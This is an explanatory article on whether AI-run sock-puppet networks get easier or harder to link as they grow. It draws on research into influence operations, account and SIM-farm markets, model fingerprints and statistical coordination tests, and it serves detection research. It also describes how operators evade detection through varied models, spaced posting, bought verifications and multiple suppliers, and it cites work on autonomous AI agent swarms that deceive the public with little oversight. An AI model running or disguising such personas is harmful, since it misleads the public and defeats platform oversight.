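# Does running more AI-controlled personas make them easier or harder to link?

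## Linked personas and the two arguments about scale

An online persona is an identity that appears to belong to one independent person or news outlet. Its operator is the person, organization or AI system acting on its own that controls it. Personas that share an operator are linked, whether or not anyone else knows it. Deceptive personas are commonly called sock puppets, and people ran them by hand long before language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write for them.

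Authors have praised their own books under false names, marketers have posed as happy customers, and governments have run covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind them. Much of the evidence on linked personas comes from such operations, because platforms and AI companies publish some of what they catch.

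The deception works only while the personas look unrelated, because ten strangers who agree are more persuasive than one person with ten accounts. An investigator who can show that the personas are linked removes that advantage. There are simple arguments both that showing the link gets easier and that it gets harder as the operator goes from ten personas to a hundred or a thousand.

### What an investigator is trying to establish

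"Exposing a network" can mean four different tasks. The most familiar is spotting one fake account from its own profile and posts. Language models have made this hard. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) puts people's accuracy at recognizing AI-written text at 50 to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Spotting a fake account also doesn't show whether it is linked to others. A fake account may have no partners, and a linked account may have a human author and an unremarkable history. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) points out that members of a coordinated group can share links and amplify posts without having unusual profiles. Investigators therefore have to compare accounts with one another. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussion on Telegram, also describes research shifting from judging individual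 accounts to judging coordination between them.

From here on, detection means establishing that a population of accounts contains a linked group, and recovery means identifying which accounts belong to it. Recovery is at least as hard as detection, because a population can show more resemblance than chance would produce without any clear sign of which accounts are alike. A search can also easily appear to have recovered a group when it hasn't. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) ran search algorithms on data from 26 known information operations. The algorithms almost always returned a cluster of accounts that acted together more than chance would predict, whether or not the cluster was the operation. Some of these clusters consisted mostly of ordinary accounts.

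Finally, attribution means identifying the operator, which an investigator can fail to do even after recovering a group. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, whose output appeared on a network of apparently fake X accounts. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts but could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

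How well anyone can do these jobs depends on what they can see. A platform such as X or Facebook can see the login addresses, devices and phone numbers of accounts on its own service, but little of what the same operator does elsewhere. The public can see only a little of this information. For example, Facebook displays the locations of some Pages' administrators, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a few Pages posing as African news outlets had administrators in Russia and Ukraine.

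An AI provider can see the instructions that produced the text. In one case in the same report, a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators then found six of them on six different X accounts. Rewriting the tweets in six different voices would not have hidden the connection from OpenAI, provided investigators could still match each post to the output, because all six came from one request. But a provider can't see what an operator generates with other tools. The report also describes a Chinese operation that had thousands of fake accounts and used models running on its own machines. The material OpenAI found online from that operation did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

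Outside researchers usually have only public behavior to work with. Silva and colleagues compare accounts on the posts they repeat, the hashtags they use and the web pages they link to. To have enough to compare, they drop any account with fewer than ten qualifying posts of a given type, along with accounts whose items are too few or too rare, so a persona that posts little may never enter the analysis. These filters kept 124 of the 699 accounts that the platform had tied to one Chinese operation, and 428 of the 503 tied to a Cuban one.

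None of these observers can ask an account to prove that it has an owner of its own. Computer scientists had already met this problem in networks of machines. Douceur's 2002 Microsoft Research paper, *The Sybil Attack*, distinguished an entity, the actual party, from an identity, which is all that others perceive of it, and gave the name "Sybil attack" to one entity forging many identities. The paper considered systems that keep copies of data on several computers in case one is hostile, which doesn't help if the computers are really one. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible, except under assumptions that no large system meets. Two strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. If the checks come one after another, a single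 party can pass any number of them by reusing the same resources. Writing in a thousand distinct voices used to be a rough test of this kind because it took more hours than one person had, but language models have removed most of that work.

### Three meanings of scale

An operator can grow in three ways, with different effects. The simplest is to run more personas. The number of linked personas is the group size, k.

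An operator can also have each persona post more. This gives investigators more material, but it also increases chance resemblance, because two busy accounts will both end up using the popular hashtags. Silva and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling hashtags among accounts in the Cuban data, which removes any real coordination. After shuffling, the median pair of equally active accounts scored about 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 when each had used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 when each had used 500. Two pairs in the original data both scored near 0.74. Fewer than 1% of shuffled comparisons scored that high for the quieter pair, but more than 90% did for the busier pair.

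The operator's personas can also come to make up a larger share of all the accounts under examination (the population, of size n). This share can fall even as the number of personas grows. An operator who runs ten times as many personas in a population a hundred times larger has a tenth of its original share. Population size also affects the share of pairs that belong to the operator. A hundred personas make up both accounts in about one of every 101 pairs in a forum of 1,000 accounts, but in only about one of every million pairs on a service with 100,000.

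### Why more personas should expose the operator

The argument that more personas are easier to link starts from the number of pairs. A set of k personas contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, and any pair might share something that two strangers would not. Ten times as many personas make roughly a hundred times as many pairs.

Each additional persona is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each persona independently has a 1% chance of a revealing slip, such as a post in the wrong language or someone else's photograph. The chance that at least one of k personas slips is 1 − 0.99^k.

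| Personas | Pairs | Chance of at least one slip | Average number of slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | over 99.9% | 10 |

On these figures, an operator with a thousand personas is all but certain to make a mistake somewhere. But the mistake exposes other personas only if somebody notices it and it leads to them, and often it doesn't lead to them. For example, one of the Pages in the OpenAI report was named "Kenya Watchtower", and Facebook's public record showed that it had earlier been named "Farmtown5". That is good reason to distrust the Page, but it doesn't show which other Pages the same operator runs.

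Operators can also build their networks so that a slip exposes only a few personas. In its China investigation, OpenAI found work reports that stressed having backup accounts and keeping the activity of different accounts apart so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. Suppose an operator divides 1,000 personas into 100 cells of ten, and a slip exposes every persona in its cell and none outside it. Each cell has a 9.6% chance of being exposed, so the operator loses about 96 personas on average and keeps 904.

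The assumption that slips are independent is also doubtful, particularly when software writes the posts. If one script writes for all thousand personas and has a 1% chance of a visible fault, the chance of any slip is 1%, however many personas there are. But the fault would appear in every account at once, and an odd error shared by a thousand accounts links them. Automation may therefore make exposure rarer but more complete.

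The number of pairs supports a more robust version of the argument, which doesn't depend on a blunder. If linked personas are on average even slightly more alike than unrelated accounts, an investigator can add up that slight excess over thousands of pairs until chance no longer explains it. This involves some double counting, because a thousand personas form 499,500 pairs but have only a thousand posting histories. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that pairs with an account in common are not independent evidence. Even so, the evidence can grow faster than the number of personas.

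### Why more personas should protect the operator

The opposing argument is that AI reduces the work of making personas different. One operation in OpenAI's February report instructed staff to post 20 times a day from each fake account. For a thousand personas that is 20,000 posts a day, and human staff facing such a quota will copy, paste and reuse phrases. A language model can write every post afresh and give each persona its own age, region, temper and spelling habits, with hardly more work for the thousandth persona than for the tenth. *TeleTwin* similarly argues that language models make it easy to avoid older giveaways, such as many accounts pushing the same content into a trending topic at the same time. If the personas on average resemble each other little more than strangers do, adding up the evidence from half a million pairs helps the investigator very little.

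An investigator does not know in advance which accounts to compare. Ten linked personas among 10,000 accounts make 45 linked pairs among nearly 50 million. A test that wrongly flags only one unlinked pair in 10,000 still produces about 5,000 false positives. Even if it catches all 45 linked pairs, more than 99% of the pairs it flags are unlinked.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) set out this worry in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI programs, called agents, that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents plan and act with little human oversight, adjust to people's reactions and can work across several platforms. According to the paper, a single adversary could run thousands of these personas. Detectors have generally looked for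 accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, which worked against bots that copied and pasted. Realistic profile pictures, local slang and irregular posting times could defeat detectors that rely on synchrony.

The article is a policy argument by 22 researchers and reports no trial of a swarm against a detector. The researchers do not conclude that links will vanish. They propose, as a first line of defense, that platforms continuously scan live traffic for statistically anomalous coordination, under public audit. They expect attackers to respond, for example by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, which also come in bursts and can look coordinated because they are. Their stated aim is to make manipulation costlier and more likely to be discovered, and they do not promise foolproof prevention.

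Some features of the swarm the authors describe would also make its personas easier to link. Its agents share an objective, which limits how far their subjects and loyalties can diverge. They also synchronize from time to time with a central node. The authors expect swarms to test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones, which would make the personas more alike again each time a version wins. The operator can easily vary the personas' wording, but if their purposes varied too, they would no longer serve the operator's objective.

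The search problem gets easier as the operator's share of accounts grows, so it protects a small group of personas far better than a large group in the same crowd. With 1,000 personas among the same 10,000 accounts, there are 499,500 linked pairs to find. A test with the same error rate that catches just one linked pair in a hundred would return about 4,995 true links and 4,950 false ones.

### What decides between them

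Both arguments depend on the signal strength, μ, which is how much more alike two linked personas are, on average, than two independent ones. Suppose an investigator already has a list of suspects and wants to know whether they are linked. Going from 100 suspects to 1,000 multiplies the number of pairs by about a hundred. If μ stays the same, the total excess similarity also grows about a hundredfold. If the pairs count as independent evidence, random variation in that total grows only with the square root of the number of pairs, or about tenfold. The excess is then about ten times larger relative to random variation, which makes the larger group easier to link. The operator would have to cut μ to about a tenth to keep the larger group as hard to link as the smaller one, and cut it further to make the larger group harder to link.

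The break-even point changes when the investigator has no list and must search a whole population. Iannucci and colleagues have derived thresholds for that case from k, n and μ. Scale still favors the operator if similarity per pair falls faster than evidence accumulates across pairs, and the investigator if similarity falls more slowly.

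## The traces personas share and the cost of varying them

To lower the signal strength, an operator has to make the personas differ in ways an investigator can see. Some differences, such as a new writing voice, are very easy to create. Others are harder, because every phone number has to come from a supplier and a new account takes years to build up an age of five years.

### Wording and the habits of the model

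Anyone who can read two accounts' posts can compare their wording. One operator's personas tend to sound alike because they argue for the same things, and often because the same model writes all their posts.

Asking the model to play different characters makes their writing distinguishable to some extent. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) pooled 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents with assigned personas and trained a classifier to identify the persona behind each text. Among the 43 personas with at least 25 texts, the classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. Some of that success probably comes from subject matter, since a nurse persona will keep mentioning hospitals.

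*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) looked more narrowly at style, using three self-introductions that models wrote for each persona. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the personas had different life stories but largely shared a style. Differences between personas accounted for about a third of the variation in features such as hedging, emotional words and first-person pronouns, and the rest came from differences between drafts by the same persona.

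Models also leave patterns in their writing that persist when the persona changes. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, and the patterns persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were trained from scratch under controlled conditions, recognizable patterns arose during ordinary training without anyone adding them.

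The variety an operator gets from a new persona therefore depends on the model. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on the same subjects under different political personas. GPT-5-mini chose almost entirely different section headings for each persona, while Llama-3.3-70B mostly reused the same ones. The rates of function words such as "the" and "of" barely changed in any condition, with similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1. The paper treats this similarity as the model's fingerprint, though any two long English texts would score fairly high.

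Two personas using the same model is weak evidence that they share an operator, because many unrelated people write with the same few models. It becomes useful when the model is rare among the accounts being examined, or when other traces also suggest a shared operator. An operator can also use several models for little extra money.

### Schedules, targets and profiles

Posting times are public too, and the platform can see when each account logs in. These times tend to coincide across personas because one scheduling program or one shift of workers runs the accounts, and because all the personas react to the same news. Varying the times takes little work. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Riga, in which the researchers kept instructions for posts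 in a spreadsheet. GPT-4o wrote the text, an image service supplied the pictures, and a commercial tool published the results on seven platforms without further human work. In a system like that, adding another schedule means filling in a few more cells. The operator still can't spread the posts out indefinitely, since a comment on an election is of little use a week after the vote.

Shared links and targets are harder to give up, because the personas must eventually mention the website or politician that the campaign is about. An operator can have most personas talk about other things most of the time, which costs no money but weakens the campaign.

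The same report includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, comparing its data from 2018–2023 and 2024–2025. Newer fake accounts relied less on hashtags and on one another, and more often commented under posts by journalists and influencers. This weakens the old pattern of fake accounts boosting each other's posts. Fake accounts may still comment on the same post, but popular posts also attract many genuine commenters, so a shared target is weaker evidence that accounts are linked.

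Profile pictures and biographies used to be good evidence for linking personas, because an operator with few photographs would reuse some, and anyone can search for a copied picture. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 now buys thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos. They also used a service that kept the same invented face consistent across platforms, so a persona can have many pictures of its own.

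### Accounts, phone numbers and connections

Many platforms show the public roughly when an account was created. Internally, they record the exact time and can see which other accounts were registered from the same place that day. An operator who needs a hundred accounts is likely to make them in batches, and even small batches can attract attention. The NATO center's team registered four accounts per platform in its 2025 test, up from two in earlier years. Facebook blocked the new accounts, YouTube asked for more phone verification, and TikTok temporarily restricted sign-ups from mobile devices. When the team automated the process, Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately, but TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube allowed the automated sign-ups.

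An operator who wants older accounts can create them and wait, or buy them. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 38,253 offers collected from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube. These prices often reflect an account's audience as well as its age. Old accounts were scarce even on these marketplaces. Of the accounts whose profiles the researchers could inspect, more than 70% were less than three and a half years old.

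Phone numbers are the best-documented cost. Most large platforms text a code to each new user, and some sellers help customers get around this check. They receive the code on banks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, and pass it to the customer. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge for verification on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.08 for a Russian number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.26 for an American one. Australian numbers averaged $3.24 and Japanese ones $4.93, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

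The cheapest phone numbers are often virtual, meaning a business phone service provides them without a SIM card for each. They tend to carry data that identifies the service, and many platforms now refuse them. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The team attributes much of the gap to the difference between virtual numbers and physical SIM cards.

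The platform and the mobile carrier both see the phone number, and the carrier can also help find the equipment. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, reports that the British carrier and the National Crime Agency located and disrupted criminal SIM farms by sharing intelligence. A carrier can find a rack of SIM cards this way without knowing what the accounts that use them post.

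Network addresses and devices are also visible mainly to the platform. They repeat when one office, server or phone runs many accounts, and each additional connection or device costs money. But a shared address can mislead. TechRadar's *SIM-Farm-as-a-Service* notes that mobile carriers give many customers the same address, so an ordinary subscriber can share one with a SIM farm.

Payments leave records with sellers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. An operator with one budget will tend to pay from the same few accounts, and using more wallets or cards takes more work. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten cryptocurrency payments that the NATO center's team had made to ten sellers of fake engagement. It could reliably trace four. The other six went through services that pool customers' money. Even a successful trace only connects a buyer to a seller, so an investigator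 would still need the seller's order records to learn which personas the money bought.

Some platforms also reveal an account's country. X now labels accounts with their country of origin, and Telegram and WhatsApp tie each account to a phone number whose prefix can reveal its country. An operator posing as a crowd of local voters therefore needs local numbers on those two apps. The Cambridge researchers found that in the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where users see no number. Many of the sellers they studied also offer ways around country labels, so an account whose label matches its claimed country could still be fake.

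Friendship links are visible to the platform and often to the public. A new persona has no friends, and the easiest ones to find are the operator's other personas. Befriending them is free, but the links expose the network. Buying followers costs little. The privacy-software company Surfshark (2026) found 1,000 fake followers advertised for $14 to $20 on Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and X. But a platform that identifies these fake accounts can look at who else they follow. Making real friends takes months of believable conversation, which AI can write but real people still have to answer.

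### Records held by the AI provider

AI attracts operators because it lets one person run many personas from one place, but this also means that requests for those personas' posts tend to reach the AI provider from one customer. An operator who splits the work among several provider accounts has to pay for and verify each one. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which sellers offer phone verification, so operators can buy this verification at a market price.

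Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own computers, and then no company has a record of the requests. The main expense is hardware, which one operator can use for all its personas, so each additional persona costs little.

The platform sees the same kinds of information whichever model wrote the posts, and the text still shows patterns typical of that model. An operator who moves from ChatGPT to a private model hides the instructions, which may be the clearest evidence of a common purpose, but does not change the traces that cost money to vary.

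### What 10, 100 and 1,000 personas cost

The table separates traces by how the cost of varying them grows.

| Trace | Who can see it | Cost of varying it for one more persona | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Anyone | Almost nothing | Nearly flat |
| Posting times | Anyone | Almost nothing | Nearly flat |
| Picture and biography | Anyone | Under a cent per image | Nearly flat |
| Links and targets | Anyone | No money, but a weaker campaign | Nearly flat in money |
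| AI provider's records | The provider | Another account, or a share of the operator's own hardware | Rises with accounts; nearly flat on own hardware |
| Phone number | Platform, carrier, seller | About $0.08 to $4.93, depending on country | Rises |
| Address and device | Mainly the platform | Another connection or device | Rises |
| Payments | Sellers, banks, exchanges | Another wallet or card | Rises |
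| Displayed country | Anyone, on some platforms | A number or connection in that country | Rises |
| Account age | Platform, often anyone | Waiting, or a median of $14 to $759 | Rises |
| Friends and followers | Platform, often anyone | $1.40 to $2 per 100 bought followers | Rises |

Multiplying the sourced prices gives a rough budget. The figures below are alternatives and add-ons, so an operator would not need every row.

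| Purchase | 10 personas | 100 personas | 1,000 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| X verification, worldwide average | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| American number, average platform | $2.60 | $26 | $260 |
| WhatsApp verification, worldwide average | $10.20 | $102 | $1,020 |
| Japanese number, average platform | $49.30 | $493 | $4,930 |
| 100 bought followers for each persona | $14–$20 | $140–$200 | $1,400–$2,000 |
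| Established X account | $170 | $1,700 | $17,000 |
| Established Instagram account | $2,980 | $29,800 | $298,000 |

A thousand new personas with American phone numbers and 100 bought followers each would cost between $1,660 and $2,260, not counting connections, devices and labor. If a seller charged for every verification attempt and only 21% worked, the numbers would cost about $1,240 instead of $260. A small business could still afford that.

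Ready-made accounts can be cheaper still. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that accounts cost an average of 1.3 euro cents on X and under one cent on Instagram. Beluri and colleagues found much higher prices, probably because the accounts differed in quality. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes another seller asking $2.10 to $40 per account.

Cheap accounts may not last. Five weeks after the NATO center's team bought fake engagement, X had removed 82% of the accounts that delivered it, while TikTok had removed only 4%. If an operator lost X accounts at that 82% rate, it would need to buy about 5,600 to have 1,000 left after five weeks. They would cost roughly €72 in total, at 1.3 cents each. That is a small expense, but the surviving accounts would have no history, and replacing the others would create new batches of accounts that the platform could notice.

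Established accounts, by contrast, may run out before an operator's money does. Beluri and colleagues found 3,319 X accounts for sale across all 11 marketplaces in five months. An operator who wanted a thousand would have to buy almost a third of them, and probably couldn't get them all at the median price.

### When unrelated operators share a supplier

Buying in bulk is the cheapest way to get many accounts, but accounts from one supplier may share a registration date, a block of phone numbers, a device type or a set of followers. These traces link the personas to one another and to the accounts of the supplier's other customers, who may have nothing to do with the operator.

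In the NATO center's experiment, researchers bought engagement for harmless posts they had written, then looked at what else the same bots were doing. Some bots reposted criticism of the Biden administration on X, while others on Bluesky followed accounts critical of Donald Trump. On Facebook, they followed Indian politicians and pages attacking Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Most of what such bots amplify is non-political, including cryptocurrency scams and advertising. An investigator who linked accounts only because the same bots followed them would have put all of these accounts, and the researchers, in one network. The owners of the political accounts may not have paid for the engagement, since a bot can follow a popular page just to look normal.

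Suppose a supplier has sold 10,000 accounts on one platform to 100 unrelated customers, 100 accounts each. The shared supplier links about 50 million pairs of accounts, but only 495,000 of those pairs, just under 1%, belong to the same operator.

The common origin still gives an investigator a place to start. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, narrowing the search to the supplier's 10,000 raises one customer's share of the account pairs a hundredfold, from about one in a million to about one in 10,000. Wording, timing or targets may then separate the customers from one another. A platform that only wants to remove fake accounts can ban the supplier's whole stock without separating the customers, but it will then learn little about who bought the accounts.

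Operators can spread their purchases over several suppliers, but this gets harder with scale. If an operator bought 100 accounts from one supplier and now wants 1,000, the break-even rule for a known list of suspects requires the average similarity of a pair to fall to a tenth of what it was. If supplier were the only trace, that would take about ten equally used suppliers, and 10,000 accounts would take about a hundred. The Cambridge researchers identified 17 sellers of phone verification and suspected that three of the ten largest were reselling, so accounts bought from different sellers could still have a common source.

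Suppliers that look separate can be connected in other ways too. Beluri and colleagues found seven advertisements for TikTok accounts, under three seller names, whose texts were 98% alike on average. The investigation that TechRadar describes found 94 SIM farms in 17 countries and 24 companies selling access to them, all linked by software from one provider in Belarus. When police in Latvia and elsewhere took down one number service in Operation SIMCARTEL, they seized 40,000 active SIM cards. According to CyberScoop, the service had supplied numbers to people in more than 80 countries. If the seized records named customers, investigators could use them to tell apart thousands of operators who had looked like one.

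One SIM card can also verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and sellers recover its cost by selling each verification separately. The same number may therefore verify one customer's Facebook account and another customer's Uber account. If the two platforms compared phone numbers, they would find a match, but it would point to the seller rather than to a single customer.

### Making each identity cost more

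Identity rules can raise prices, as Japan and Australia show. A Japanese number cost about 49 times as much as a British one, but an operator who doesn't need to look Japanese can buy the British number. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to close this gap by giving each person one credential, wherever they live. World ID scans a person's iris and checks that it hasn't been registered before. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing which one. Idena has all its members solve puzzles during the same two-minute window, so that one person can't easily do it twice. This applies Douceur's simultaneous test, and it works only if AI can't solve the puzzles.

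Under such a scheme, the operator could still run a thousand personas by paying real people to lend their credentials. If each person charged $50, the total would be $50,000, compared with $100 for a thousand phone verifications on X. Any of those people could also reveal the arrangement.

The main objection is privacy. A system that recognizes everyone's body or documents could become a tool of surveillance, and people can't replace their iris data if it leaks. Cryptography can hide which credential someone used, but users still have to trust whoever runs the scanner and the registry. People without documents or access to the device may lose the ability to speak online at all. These problems affect every honest user, including those with good reasons for keeping a second, anonymous account.

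## Testing whether two accounts are more alike than chance

Two accounts that post the same link may have one operator, or their owners may read the same newspaper. To judge which is more likely, an investigator needs a null model, a statistical description of how alike independent accounts would be. The same pair can look suspicious under one null model and ordinary under another.

### From shared actions to a network

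*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general procedure that many researchers still follow. The investigator chooses a type of action, such as reposting, and lists which accounts acted on which items. The investigator then gives each pair of accounts a similarity score based on the items they have in common, draws a network with a line between every pair that scores highly, and looks for clusters. Two accounts can be connected in this network even if they have never replied to or followed each other.

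In one of their case studies, the researchers linked accounts that had used the same username. Twitter let people change usernames, so an operator could move a persona's name from one account to another. Twenty-three accounts took the same name within five days, which the researchers suspect was an attempt to keep using a persona after people had reported it. Another six accounts had politics that suggested different owners, but they were linked because they passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. They seemed to be raising money from both sides.

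A shared item is better evidence when few accounts use it. Silva and colleagues therefore give each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a hashtag that 5,000 of them used gets a weight of 1.1, and one that only ten used gets 6.9. The similarity score measures how closely two accounts' weighted lists of items match.

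Many researchers also require the two actions to fall within a set time window. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 known campaigns. Short windows found tightly synchronized accounts, while longer ones found slower coordination but could also link people who had seen the same popular post independently. Researchers have not agreed on a standard length. An operator can evade the test by spacing posts further apart than the window.

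### Scoring one pair

For each item that both accounts acted on, Iannucci and colleagues measure the time from each action by one account to the next action by the other. They average these gaps, so they don't have to choose a window. They then create 100 versions of the data with randomized times and measure the average gap in each. If r of the random versions have an average gap at least as short as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/101. A small p-value means that independent accounts would rarely act so close together.

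Suppose two accounts each post the same three links once, with these results:

| Link | Real gap | Random versions with a gap at least as short | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 4 of 100 | 5/101 = 0.050 |
| B | 11 minutes | 9 of 100 | 10/101 = 0.099 |
| C | 40 minutes | 19 of 100 | 20/101 = 0.198 |

The investigator now combines the three p-values using Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. The result here is 13.9. Independent accounts would produce a value at least that high about 3.1% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.031. Multiplying the p-values gives about 0.001, which exaggerates the evidence, because even three unremarkable p-values of 0.5 multiply to 0.125.

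The pair's score is −ln(p) − 1, which comes to 2.47. Subtracting 1 sets the average score of independent pairs at zero, so the signal strength μ is the average score of linked pairs. A pair with a p-value of 0.5 scores −0.31. A pair with only one item in common cannot score above 3.62, because 100 random versions cannot produce a p-value below 1/101.

This test measures only timing. It doesn't account for how unlikely it is that both accounts would post those three links at all, and it gives a score of zero to any pair with no items in common. Personas that post the same three obscure links on different days could therefore go undetected. Silva and colleagues' shuffling test could catch them, because it checks whether two accounts share more items than their activity and the items' popularity would explain. Both tests have little to compare if an operator gives every persona its own links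 and hashtags.

### Four definitions of chance

The result also depends on how the investigator randomizes the times. Iannucci and colleagues compare four null models, which differ in the kinds of matching they treat as innocent.

Suppose two accounts posted the same news link four minutes apart, and the data cover 90 days. Both accounts were active only during the same week and posted only between noon and 1 p.m. Everyone who posted the link did so within ten minutes of its publication. If two posts fall at random within a period of L minutes, the chance that they are at most four minutes apart is 1 − (1 − 4/L)². The null models use different values of L, so they produce very different probabilities.

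| Null model | How it redraws the time of a post | What it treats as innocent | Chance of a gap of four minutes or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Any time between the first and last action of that type in the data | Being active in the same period as everyone else | 0.006% |
| Uniform-account | Any time between the account's own first and last actions | Having been active in the same week | 0.08% |
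| Account-activity | The same date, at an hour typical of the account on that weekday | Posting at lunchtime | 13% |
| Item-virality | A time at which some account acted on the same item | Reacting to the same breaking news | 64% |

Under a stricter null model, fewer unrelated pairs look coordinated, but real coordination can also look like chance. Iannucci and colleagues measured this on 26 known operations, using ordinary accounts as controls. Under the uniform-modality model, pairs from the same operation averaged 3.43, and control pairs typically averaged 0.055, slightly above the zero expected for independent accounts. Under the item-virality model, control pairs averaged almost exactly zero, but same-operation pairs averaged only 0.37. Same-operation pairs scored between these extremes under the other two models, at 2.57 for uniform-account and 0.73 for account-activity.

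The item-virality model loses some of the best evidence, which comes from rare items. Suppose only two accounts in the data posted an obscure link, one at 10:00 and the other at 10:04. The model can redraw their times only from those two, so every random version has a gap of either zero or four minutes. All 100 random gaps are at least as short as the real one, so the p-value is 1 and the link counts as no evidence that the accounts are connected.

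The looser models separated the known operations from ordinary accounts more clearly, but the data may exaggerate the difference. Researchers had collected at most 100 posts from each control account, on the dates when the operation was active. The uniform-account model spreads an account's posts over its own active period, so under this model the same four-minute gap is far less likely to occur by chance between two long-running operation accounts than between two controls. The data also include only operations that the platform caught, so they may be missing personas with well-disguised schedules, which are the kind an AI operator would try to create.

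None of the four models accounts for both daily habits and breaking news. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that a joint model could account for both, at the risk of counting even more of the real coordination as chance.

Even a good null model cannot distinguish one operator from several people who cooperate openly. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), a study of the 2019 British election, found that one extremely coordinated group consisted of protesting activists. The classifier in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) misclassified legitimate communities as state operations, sometimes because many people were reacting to the same real event. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every suspicious cluster and its posts.

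### False links among billions of pairs

False positives become a bigger problem on larger platforms. 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so even a test that wrongly links only one in a million independent pairs produces about 5,000 false links.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) describes as the most restrictive of the standard methods. It divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false link at or below 5%, an investigator testing 45 pairs would link a pair only if its p-value is below 0.05/45, or one in 900.

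The table applies this correction to Iannucci and colleagues' timing test. The last column uses the lowest possible p-value, 1/101, for every shared item, so real pairs would usually need more items.

| Accounts searched | Pairs | Expected false links at one in a million | p-value needed after correction | Fewest shared items that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.00005 | 1 in 900 | 2 |
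| 100 | 4,950 | 0.005 | 1 in 99,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 million | 7 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 50 | 1 in 1 billion | 9 |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 5,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 11 |

The minimum number of shared items grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. Going from 1,000 accounts to 100,000 multiplies the pairs by 10,000 but adds only four items to the minimum. Busy personas that keep promoting the same links could still exceed it. But on a large platform, this test would miss all of a thousand quiet personas if no two had more than five items in common. A test that pools many pairs might still find them. Running more random versions per item would lower the minimum but take more computing.

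The correction also causes investigators to miss real links. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are not actually linked. An investigator willing to check 100 leads and discard ten can use a less strict threshold than one who needs every link to be right.

Silva and colleagues do not correct for the number of comparisons and use their results only to rank accounts. In their Cuban data, they sampled about 800,000 pairs of accounts that shared at least one hashtag. Fewer than 1% of these pairs had a p-value below 0.01. About 1% would by chance alone, so a p-value of 0.01 on its own is very weak evidence that two accounts are linked.

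### Checking against ordinary users

An investigator can compare suspected accounts with real people who discussed the same subjects at the same time, rather than relying entirely on a mathematical null model. This comparison can reverse a finding. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported intentional, strategic interaction among the operations of thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran.

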